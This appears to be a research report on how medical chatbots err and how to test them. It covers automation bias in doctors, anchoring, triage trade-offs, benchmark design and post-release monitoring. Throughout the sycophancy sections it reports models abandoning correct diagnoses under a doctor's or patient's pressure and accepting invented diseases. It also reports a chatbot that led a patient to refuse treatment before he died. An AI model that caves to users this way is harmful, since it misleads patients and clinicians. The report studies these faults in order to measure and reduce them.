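| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

The two columns show how much a doctor can learn when a model changes its answer to agree with them. GPT-4o did so almost as often when the doctor was wrong as when the doctor was right. By Bayes' rule, its agreement should multiply the odds that the doctor is right by about 100/97, which leaves them almost unchanged. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to change its answer after a correct argument as after a wrong one, so its agreement is evidence that the doctor is right. But it didn't change its answer after nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. These ratios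 are rough, because the two columns come from different cases.

The safest way to phrase an objection depends on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning dropped a correct diagnosis more often when the doctor gave reasons for a wrong one (46%) than when the doctor simply asserted it (17%). The pattern was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 43% with reasons and 74% without.

The newest models in this study date from late 2025, and some may have been trained on the published cases. The simulated doctors also wrote short, polished arguments, unlike the hurried notes written in a real clinic.

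### Doctors who saw deliberately wrong advice

To measure the model's influence on doctors, researchers need advice that they know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that used such advice in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from GPT-4o along with the usual reference works.

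Half of the doctors received GPT-4o's advice unchanged. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. Doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on a scale that covered the differential, the evidence for it and the next steps. Doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3%, which was 14.0 points lower after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases for doctors with flawed advice, compared with 90.5% for those with unchanged advice.

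The advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it. If the scores average all six vignettes and the errors lowered scores only in the three vignettes with flawed advice, the loss in those three was about 28 points.

The trial shows that training did not fully protect doctors from flawed AI advice, but all 44 had the training, so it cannot show whether training helped. Because the trial also had no group without AI, it cannot show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice or only deprived them of the help that the other group received.

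The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy well below their unaided level.

Experience gives some protection, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study did not test an LLM, and a mammogram score is easier to accept without thinking than a paragraph of reasoning, so the effects may differ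 in size with LLMs.

Being sceptical about AI may not do much to stop physicians from following its mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment with an AI system that misclassified patients, most physicians followed the misclassification regardless of what they thought of AI or of that system's reliability.

### Why doctors often gain from ordinary advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before and after seeing advice from CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical sources. In this study, CORA ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The errors in the advice were CORA's own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw the advice to 82.6% afterwards.

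Their counts help explain why wrong advice can be harmful while advice as a whole is useful. Advice can change the result only when the doctor and the model disagree and one of them is right:

change in accuracy = A × r − B × s

Here A is the share of decisions in which the doctor is wrong and the model right, and r is how often the doctor then accepts the model's advice. B is the share in which the doctor is right and the model wrong, and s is how often the doctor then gives up the right answer.

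Of 736 decisions, the doctor was wrong and CORA right in 171 (23%), and doctors accepted CORA's advice in 64% of these. The doctor was right and CORA wrong in 48 (6.5%), and doctors accepted the advice in 35% of these. Accepting CORA's advice therefore raised accuracy by 14.9 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 2.3 in the second, both measured across all decisions. Doctors also changed six other correct answers to wrong ones, which brings the net gain to 11.8 points.

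The Pakistani trial deliberately made B large by planting errors in half of the vignettes. It therefore measures how vulnerable doctors are to wrong advice, while trials with ordinary advice measure the balance of help and harm for a particular model on particular cases, so the two kinds of result are compatible. B should shrink as models improve, but s may rise if doctors stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

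An accurate model may still not help doctors, because r can be low. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement, although GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises more recent results from meta-analyses, in which doctors with LLM help did better on average on several diagnostic measures, though many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

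In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a system based on GPT-4o that displays suggestions while the doctor talks to the patient. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors named the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favours the system because the doctors without it could not look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the system.

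This study also included a check on automation bias. The system made suggestions in every consultation but showed them to doctors in only about half. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them too. Counting every shared error as automation bias would therefore greatly exaggerate it. The 17-point difference is a fairer estimate, but it could be due to chance.

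### Ranked lists and convincing citations

How a model presents its advice may affect how readily doctors follow its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from text and images.

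Step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, while a single diagnosis or a ranked list brought no clear improvement. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists given the ranked list followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those given a single diagnosis or step-by-step explanations.

This is surprising, since a list of alternatives should keep doctors from fixing on one diagnosis, but in this experiment they seem to have taken the top of the list as the answer. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones, so the gap may partly reflect which cases it got wrong. The model also diagnosed more cases correctly when it explained its steps (80%, compared with 65% for the top of the ranked list). When the researchers looked only at cases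 in which the three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step explanations no longer had a clear advantage.

Citations can have a similar effect. When CORA was wrong, doctors kept the right diagnosis in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought that none of its sources supported the answer, but in only eight of 23 if they thought that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues rightly call this a safety risk, but the doctors judged the sources themselves, and a doctor already persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously. To learn whether the citations cause the mistakes, researchers would have to show doctors the same wrong answer with and without them.

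### Who should go first?

The model cannot anchor a doctor who commits to a view before seeing the model's, but the doctor may anchor the model if he then shares his view with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctor-first and model-first orders with 70 US doctors in the winter of 2024–25. The model was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its views with the doctor's and criticise both.

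One group of doctors saw the model's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the chat with the case, and then revised them. The first group scored 85%. The second group scored 75% before seeing the model's analysis and 82% after. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group scored 8.9 points higher.

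That seems to favour showing doctors the model's answer first, but GPT-4 scored 87% by itself on these six cases, and seeing good advice early helps. The trial had too few wrong suggestions to show how much harm comes from seeing bad advice early, and that harm is the main reason to make doctors commit to their own answer first. Even so, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after doctors consulted the model and rose in 52.

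The doctors' diagnoses influenced the model's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

The trial therefore changed both whether the doctor committed to a diagnosis first and whether the model saw the doctor's answer. A clinic could separate these by having the doctor write down a diagnosis, giving the model only the facts of the case, and then comparing the two diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues used a similar design, in which doctors answered first and CORA never saw their answers, but did not test the opposite order. Everett and colleagues describe their trial as exploratory.

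### When the patient names a disease

Patients also bring their own theories to a chatbot. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in October. Each model first listed the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on their own diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms, so the model had no medical reason to change its answer.

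The patient's wrong diagnosis was sometimes close to the correct one, sometimes an unrelated disease and sometimes a disease that the researchers had made up. On average, the models adopted it as their first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the correct diagnosis. The rate was highest (43.0%) when patients said that they had a rare disease and that doctors had dismissed them for years.

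The two consumer models in the test did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one in 2.8% of conversations, and the older Gemma 3 27B accepted one half the time.

A model may also change its diagnosis without adopting the patient's suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had suggested at first. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65% of the time when a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease. Models may treat such doubt as a request for another answer. On cases adapted from medical licensing questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points of accuracy after three rounds of insistence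 on a close but wrong diagnosis.

Some of these changes in diagnosis are ordinary inconsistency rather than sycophancy. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 19.5% of the diagnoses it had expressed most confidence in even when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning modes. In the Lopez study, reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Being hard to correct is a drawback when the patient is right, as someone with a rare disease whom doctors have dismissed for years may be.

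### What the patient's chatbot does to the visit

Unlike the AMIE trial, an experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, had a comparison group. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly offered a medical chatbot to half of the patients who booked appointments with 117 doctors in June 2025. The comparison covers 11,666 visits. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, and two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them.

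The chatbot usually warned about medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. In line with this advice, patients with access to it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (from a baseline of 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test (from 23%). If the whole effect came from the patients who used the chatbot, it lowered their chance of a prescription by about 27 points and raised their chance of a test by about 16. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views.

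So a chatbot can influence a doctor who never sees it. The experiment does not show whether that influence was good. The hospital's doctors may have been prescribing too much, and patients with access to the chatbot were, if anything, slightly less likely to return within two weeks. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of having a chatbot, not of arriving with a particular diagnosis, so the results cannot show how often doctors adopted a chatbot's wrong diagnosis.

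Patients with access to AI said they were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though only 13% of all patients answered the survey. Doctors found patients who had used AI easier to talk to but less likely to comply.

In rare cases, not complying with medical advice can be fatal. Manoranjan and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report about Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot cited, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused the treatment. By the time he changed his mind it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

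## How can one system be tested for all four faults?

One set of test conversations can measure all four faults if the chatbot has to question the patients and some of them are anxious or play down their symptoms. No published benchmark seems to do this. The best-known ones mostly score a single reply to a written message, so a chatbot can do well on them and still mishandle someone who asks about the same chest pain every night.

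### Deciding what a good answer is

Testers first have to specify who will use the system and who will read its answers. A consumer chatbot needs to be tested on everything the public might ask about, including emergencies. If doctors will read the output, they have to take part in the test too, and some should see advice with planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial.

Several clinicians then set the reference standard. Each should rate every case alone, and the testers should publish the separate ratings along with the final answer. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, three physicians agreed almost perfectly on urgency (a kappa of 0.90). But all three were investigators on the study, and one had compiled the guidelines they all used. They had good reasons to use shared guidelines, but outside clinicians might have agreed less.

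*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports how often physicians agreed on individual pieces of advice. Its benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians rated every plausible action in each case, such as ordering a urine test, on a scale from 1 to 9. The cases included 4,249 actions, and the physicians agreed on 95.5% of those that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate.

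That figure slightly overstates agreement, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 were counted as agreeing even though, on this scale, leaving out an action rated 7 does mild harm and leaving out one rated 9 does severe harm. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by calling a harm severe only when all three physicians had rated it severe.

Publishing how often clinicians disagree also helps readers judge how high a score could reasonably be. In the psychiatric triage test, a chatbot that matched one clinician 63% of the time would do about as well as the other clinician.

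### Patients who answer questions

The cases should cover every level of urgency. The urgent ones should include illnesses that are still getting worse as well as textbook emergencies, because ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke but missed nearly every version of one asthma attack.

For each case, a clinician writes a fact sheet. The sheet for the 54-year-old woman with the tight chest might contain 30 facts, but she volunteers only three: her chest feels tight, it began on Sunday, and she had been moving boxes. She says that climbing stairs brings on the tightness only if the chatbot asks what triggers it. If the sheet doesn't cover a question, she says she isn't sure. Every chatbot is therefore tested on the same patient, but one that asks good questions gets more of the facts.

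Models are still weak at asking questions. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) summarises studies in which models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, work with incomplete information or revise a decision. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that audits medical benchmarks, sorted one benchmark's grading criteria into eight kinds and compared ten leading current models. The models did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, with a median pass rate of 66%. GPT-6 Astra met 74% of these criteria and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 55%.

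An LLM can play the patient from the fact sheet, which is much cheaper than hiring people. But simulated patients did far better than real participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues, so testers should repeat a sample of the conversations with people.

Each case also needs more than one kind of patient. A patient who minimises symptoms might write that it's probably nothing and he doesn't want to bother anyone, but admit when asked that he had to stop halfway up the stairs. An anxious patient might have had two normal heart examinations and ask about the same tightness on four evenings, in different words each time. She should use the same account each time so that the chatbot can draw on any memory the product has. A few of the anxious patients must really be having a heart attack, so that a chatbot can't pass by telling every anxious person to relax.

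The chatbot should reply in its normal format, because forcing a different one can by itself change the triage result. LLMs can do most of the grading of the thousands of free-text conversations if physicians check a sample. NOHARM's automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78). Running the same LLM judge twice is a poor substitute for the physicians' check. In the emotional-support test by Huang and colleagues, scores varied about 15 times as much between judges from different model families as between repeated runs of one judge.

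### One measure for each fault

For each fault, the table gives a primary measure and a way a developer could improve that measure while making the chatbot worse.

| Fault | Primary measure | How to improve it at the patient's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged urgency | Missed emergencies, multiplied by an agreed weight, plus needless urgent referrals, per 1,000 users | Warn everyone about rare dangers, including people with health anxiety |
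| Over-validated health anxiety | Share of conversations with anxious patients in which the chatbot overstates the danger or repeats reassurance it has already given | Calm everyone, including the patient with a heart attack |
| Overlong differentials | F1 score against the clinicians' list of conditions worth considering | Leave out unlikely but deadly conditions |
| Anchoring | Share of decisive late facts that change the leading diagnosis, minus the share of irrelevant late facts that do | Hedge until the end of the conversation, with a long list |

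The anxiety measure scores the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users. Only a trial that gives users anxiety questionnaires over several weeks could show whether lower-scoring replies leave them less anxious.

For differentials, the F1 score is better than top-k accuracy, which never penalises a longer list. But F1 counts a missed blood clot the same as a missed cold, so testers should also report how often the list leaves out a dangerous condition.

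The anchoring measure needs two endings for each case. The woman always mentions the boxes first. In the decisive ending she says that the tightness comes on when she climbs stairs, and in the irrelevant one she says that she slept badly. If a model changes its leading diagnosis in 70% of cases with a decisive ending and 20% of those with an irrelevant one, its score is the difference, 50 points. A model that never changes its diagnosis scores zero, and so does one that always changes it. Agreement scores at several stages of the conversation can help show where a model stops using new evidence.

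Testers need to report the four results together, for the same version of the chatbot, because a single change can affect all of them. An instruction to mention serious causes would probably reduce missed emergencies, but it would also lengthen the lists of possible diagnoses and frighten anxious users. Averaging the results would hide this trade-off. For example, the sharp drop in advice restraint from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 lowered the average over Huang and colleagues' nine scales by only 0.32 points.

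### When is extra caution worth it?

Suppose 10,000 people consult a chatbot and 200 of them have an emergency. The figures below are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 200 | 20 | 4 |
| Other users over-triaged, out of 9,800 | 980 | 2,940 |
| Users triaged correctly, out of 10,000 | 9,000 | 7,056 |

A is right far more often, but B catches 16 more emergencies. B also leads to 1,960 extra visits, about 122 for each additional emergency it catches.

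B misses 16 fewer emergencies than A but causes 1,960 more needless visits, so it is the better system if missing an emergency is more than about 122 times as bad as a needless visit. The harm of a needless visit includes the bill, the lost evening and the longer wait for other patients. If a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 50, A does less harm (1,980 units against 3,140 for B). If a missed emergency counts as 200, B does less (3,740 against 4,980 for A).

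The earlier rule about testing for a blood clot also works for a single user. If p is the chance of an emergency, the chatbot should send the user to hospital when pM is greater than (1 − p)V, that is, when

p > V / (V + M)

The 122 in the example comes from this threshold. B sends 1,976 people to hospital whom A does not. The 16 emergencies are among them, so their average chance of an emergency is 0.8%, which is the threshold when M is about 122 times V.

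The comparison depends heavily on who uses the system, so the testers have to define the users first. If one user in ten had an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, B would lead to only about 22 extra visits for each additional emergency it caught. If one in 500 did, it would lead to about 1,250.

It also depends on the individual. For the person whose chest pain doctors have examined more than 20 times, p is lower, and V is higher because a needless visit increases the worry. A new pattern of pain would raise p.

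Most chatbots can also recommend something in between, such as seeing a doctor the same day. Suppose that a needless emergency visit counts as 1 and a needless same-day appointment as 0.3. Sending an emergency home counts as 200, and sending it to a same-day appointment as 40 because of the delay. The expected harms are then:

- at home: 200p
- same-day care: 40p + 0.3(1 − p)
- emergency department: 1 − p

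Staying at home is best when the chance of an emergency is below about 0.2%, same-day care is best between about 0.2% and 1.7%, and the emergency department is best above that. If same-day care weren't an option, the chatbot would have to send everyone with a chance above 0.5% to hospital.

No experiment can determine these weights. Patients, doctors and insurers will probably disagree about them, so testers should publish the number of each type of error and show the result for several choices of weights.

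### How many cases are enough?

No supervisor stopped any of AMIE's 100 chats. If supervisors stopped 3% of such chats in the long run, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the trial is just about compatible with a true rate of 3%. More generally, when an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n. To show that fewer than one chat in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a team would need about 3,000 chats without a failure.

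Comparing two systems also takes more emergencies than most tests include. System A misses 10% of emergencies and system B misses 2%. A test needs about 140 separate emergencies for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or somewhat fewer if it gives both the same cases. Since only 2% of the users in the example have an emergency, collecting 140 emergencies from ordinary use would take about 7,000 people.

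Test writers therefore include far more emergencies than occur in real life, which is sensible as long as they adjust the results afterwards. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* from Cortico, a clinical software maker, scores whether models flag the right patients for prompt attention. Of its 900 synthetic patients, 640 are serious cases. A model that flagged everybody would be right for 71% of these patients, but for only 2% of the users in the example.

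Variants of one case add much less information than new cases. In its four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15, 13, 5 and none of the 16 variants. If n is the number of answers, m the number per vignette and ρ (rho) the correlation between answers to the same vignette, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With these counts, ρ is about 0.6, so the 64 answers carry roughly as much information about emergencies as six independent ones. Four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ well, but the effective number is certainly far below 64. The variants can still show whether a friend's remark changes the advice, because everything else about the patient stays the same.

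Ignoring this kind of clustering can produce false findings. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79.3% when its triage was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, a small but statistically clear difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no clear link between confidence and accuracy when they compared answers to the same vignette. The chatbot apparently reported higher confidence on easier cases, which doesn't help a user judge whether a particular answer is right.

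Repeated runs also help, because a model may answer the same message differently each time. *IatroBench* (2026), which scores the harm from what a chatbot leaves out, averages five answers per model for 18 of its 60 scenarios but uses a single answer for the other 42, where a bad score could be due to chance.

### What the large benchmarks measure

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the best-known health benchmark for chatbots. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic scenarios, developed with 262 doctors, and about 48,000 grading criteria. The newer HealthBench Professional has 525 questions from clinicians.

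OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, compared with 56.5 for GPT-5.5, and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 51.8. It scored 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, it scored 95.5, about the same as GPT-5.5's 95.6.

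OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that the remaining differences between their scores are a poor guide to quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, but that benchmark contains only clinicians' questions, so it doesn't replace HealthBench for anyone choosing a chatbot for the public. *InclusionMed* dropped HealthBench for a similar reason: eight models of very different strength scored too close together. It considered 388 benchmarks and kept five, and none of those five is mainly about helping patients.

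NOHARM measures the potential for harm directly. In tests that ran mostly in May and June 2026, following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Clinical tools that look up medical sources had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it, so the rates probably overstate the risk for a doctor who reads the advice with some judgement.

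These benchmarks cover triage errors better than the other three faults. Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's themes, but the system card gives no separate score for it, so we can't tell how many emergencies GPT-6 Astra missed. NOHARM can penalise both needless trips to the emergency department and missed referrals, but most of its cases aren't urgent. MedSafe-Dx also covers both kinds of error, but it starts from a finished summary of the patient, so the model doesn't have to gather information by asking questions.

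None of them measures health anxiety. Wu and colleagues told their physicians to rate only medical harm. The framework in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) includes psychological harm, which a panel of LLMs would judge. OpenAI's mental health tests are closer in method to what is needed. In these, a simulated user talks to the model at length and reacts to its replies, and graders check how many replies comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But a model can comply with policies on all three and still answer a user who asks the same question about ALS every evening.

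Some benchmarks discourage long answers, but they don't necessarily discourage long differentials. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. At that rate, a 100-character line listing five extra diseases would lower the score by about 0.3 points, and one disease that matched a grading criterion could easily add more than that. NOHARM penalises harmful advice, but physicians rated many merely wasteful actions as "uncertain", and those actions have no harm rating.

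A private test by *InclusionMed* penalises extra diagnoses more directly. It contains 312 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and an answer counts only if the main diagnosis is right and the case supports every other diagnosis the model adds. However, it scores conclusions drawn from complete cases, so it doesn't test whether a differential is useful while information is still missing.

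Anchoring is the fault they miss most clearly. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the model's task in HealthBench is to respond to the user's last message. Graders therefore never see whether the model would revise its own earlier answer. NOHARM also uses single messages. It includes ten variants of each case with details that should not affect the advice, and every model did worse on these. That is good evidence that irrelevant details distract models, but it does not show whether models revise their answers when they should. Only 79 of the 388 benchmarks that *InclusionMed* considered involve more than one round of conversation.

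Combined rankings do not fill these gaps. Gemini 4 Argon ranks first in *InclusionMed*'s index with 49.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 48.9 each. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* with 58. That index covers medical knowledge, office tasks, long records and avoiding invented facts, among other things, but has no component for any of the four faults. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) groups its tests by clinical task, such as making decisions or writing notes, but a single fault can affect several tasks.

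### Testing the product people use

A benchmark may test a model at a higher reasoning setting than most people use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting in its products, because this covers the vast majority of use, and tests capability at the highest. *InclusionMed* ran nearly all its models at a high setting, so its results are a poor guide to the quick replies someone gets on a phone.

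The product around a model can also affect the results. Wu and colleagues entered some NOHARM cases by hand into medical AI products and also tested the same systems through their developer interfaces. The products did worse in every available comparison. The two tests were run up to two months apart, so updates may explain part of the gap. A team that wants to know how a product behaves should access it the way its users do, with the same default settings, memory and safety banners.

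The team should then repeat the whole test after every update, including the parts that the update was not supposed to affect. Some of the cases have to stay private, or a developer could train the next version on them. When Wu and colleagues deliberately gave two models access to the public NOHARM cases and answers, the models did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

Companies do not always announce updates. The team can run a small fixed set of cases every week to detect changes in a chatbot and decide when to run the full test.

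### What monitoring can and cannot detect

After release, a company can look for faults in real conversations. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that automatic monitors check health conversations for possible factual errors, and that the share of replies with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months. The drop is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the rate itself or say how many errors the monitors miss. A factual check would also overlook true statements that worsen an anxious user's fear.

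Monitoring works well for detecting changes across many users. If a chatbot advises far fewer people to go to the emergency department in the week after an update, or its lists of diagnoses grow from five entries to nine, the company can see this within days. It could also see that one user has asked about the same symptom on 30 evenings, which no single-message benchmark would show. However, looking for this raises privacy questions.

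Rare errors are much harder to find. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a missed emergency, and a monitor flags 90 of these along with 1% of the others. Doctors could read all 1,089 flagged conversations, of which about one in 12 contains a real miss. But the ten misses that the monitor didn't flag are among almost 99,000 other conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would probably contain none of them.

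In consumer use, the company usually doesn't learn what happened to the patient either. Somebody who stays at home on a chatbot's advice and recovers looks the same in the records as somebody who stays at home and dies, since both stop writing. The conversation also doesn't include symptoms the user never mentioned, or show that a doctor read a summary the next morning and stopped looking for other causes.

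Clinics can run better tests because they know who their patients are. A clinic that uses a chatbot before visits could check how many patients went to an emergency department within a week after the chatbot told them to wait. It could also compare doctors' diagnoses with and without the chatbot's summary.

### What a test report should contain

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose so that others can judge and repeat a study. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate LLMs in medicine, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, and DECIDE-AI covers early trials with real patients, such as the trial of AMIE.

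The ChatGPT Health study shows how such disclosure helps. Ramaswamy and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM by publishing their prompt and stating that they had used one template for all 960 questions and tried no other wording. Other researchers could therefore compare that prompt with a more natural one to see how much the format mattered.

None of these guidelines sets a pass mark, and a study can follow one and still include only four emergency cases. A report on all four faults should also give each clinician's ratings, the number of separate cases behind every percentage, and the product's version, settings and test dates. Settings are easy to get wrong. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the test.

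## Which safeguards reduce these errors, and what do they cost?

Having a doctor check the chatbot's work is the safeguard with the most evidence behind it, but also the most expensive. Fixed rules, required questions and shorter lists are much cheaper, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Some of them also protect one kind of patient while increasing the risk to another.

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the model's prompt, but it is unreliable. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health test, four of six models did worse with a long triage instruction than when simply asked for a letter answer, and planning prompts did not eliminate anchoring. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that takes a patient's history but must not give medical advice. The prompt included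 this ban, but a model tuned to be helpful may still offer a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one, so a second model checked each reply and could rewrite it up to three times.

### Rules that override the model

A warning-sign rule sets a minimum level of care, whatever the model concludes. It could work like this:

1. A program reads the conversation and fills in a form, with entries such as "chest tightness: yes" and "comes on with exertion: yes".
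2. It compares the form with a list of dangerous combinations that physicians have written.
3. If one matches, the chatbot may advise more urgent care than the rule requires, but never less.

Such rules target under-triage, especially when a model identifies a fact but doesn't use it. A rule about failed inhalers would have prevented ChatGPT Health's advice that the asthma patient could wait a day or two. Rules are also easy to inspect, and the same form always produces the same result.

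But a rule can only use facts that the conversation has brought out. Vedadi and colleagues gave their version of AMIE 60 simulated patients, each with a list of ten warning signs worth asking about. The chatbot covered 64% of the signs, compared with 40% and 52% for two groups of clinicians. If a rule needs two such facts, and the chances of getting each are independent, the chatbot will have both only about 41% of the time (0.642²). The researchers point out that a good clinician would not ask about every item on such a list, but deciding which questions to skip takes judgement that a rule doesn't have.

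Fixed logic is no guarantee of accuracy either, as the very uneven results of conventional symptom checkers show.

The main side effect of these safeguards is false alarms, which add up for people who ask often. Suppose a rule wrongly sends a user to hospital in 5% of conversations. Someone who asks once will probably not get a false alarm, but someone who asks every evening for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰), if the evenings are independent. A rate that looks low in a test could therefore be quite harmful to a person with health anxiety.

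### Questions and measurements before advice

Kenny Lin, a family doctor, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots have to ask for facts that patients may not know are relevant, not just process what patients tell them. He bases this on the ChatGPT Health test and the trial by Bean and colleagues.

The restricted version of AMIE does this in phases. It first takes a general history, then lists provisional diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. Before finishing, it summarises the patient's account and asks the patient to correct it. This last step takes little effort and could catch errors such as AMIE's mix-up in Boston about whether an operation was in the past or the future. The study did not test the system with and without these phases, so it can't show how much each one helps.

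In a direct comparison, ChatGPT Health over-triaged far fewer non-urgent cases when the prompt included vital signs and test results, but it missed about as many emergencies as it did without them. Including these measurements may therefore save people needless visits without making the chatbot much safer.

They can also do harm. Someone having a heart attack should not spend time looking for a blood-pressure monitor, and an anxious person may, like Pan, find it hard to stop using one.

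A sensible compromise is to require only questions whose answers could change the advice, starting with the most urgent. For the 54-year-old woman who moved boxes, the answer to "Does it come on when you climb stairs?" could change the advice from staying at home to seeing a doctor that day, while the answer to "How have you been sleeping?" probably couldn't.

### Saying when to get help

Safety-netting is British doctors' term for telling a patient which changes should prompt them to seek help, how soon and where. It limits the damage from under-triage because the patient can correct the mistake later. "If the tightness comes back while you are resting, call an ambulance" is a much better safety net than "See a doctor if you're worried", because the patient does not have to judge how serious the symptom is.

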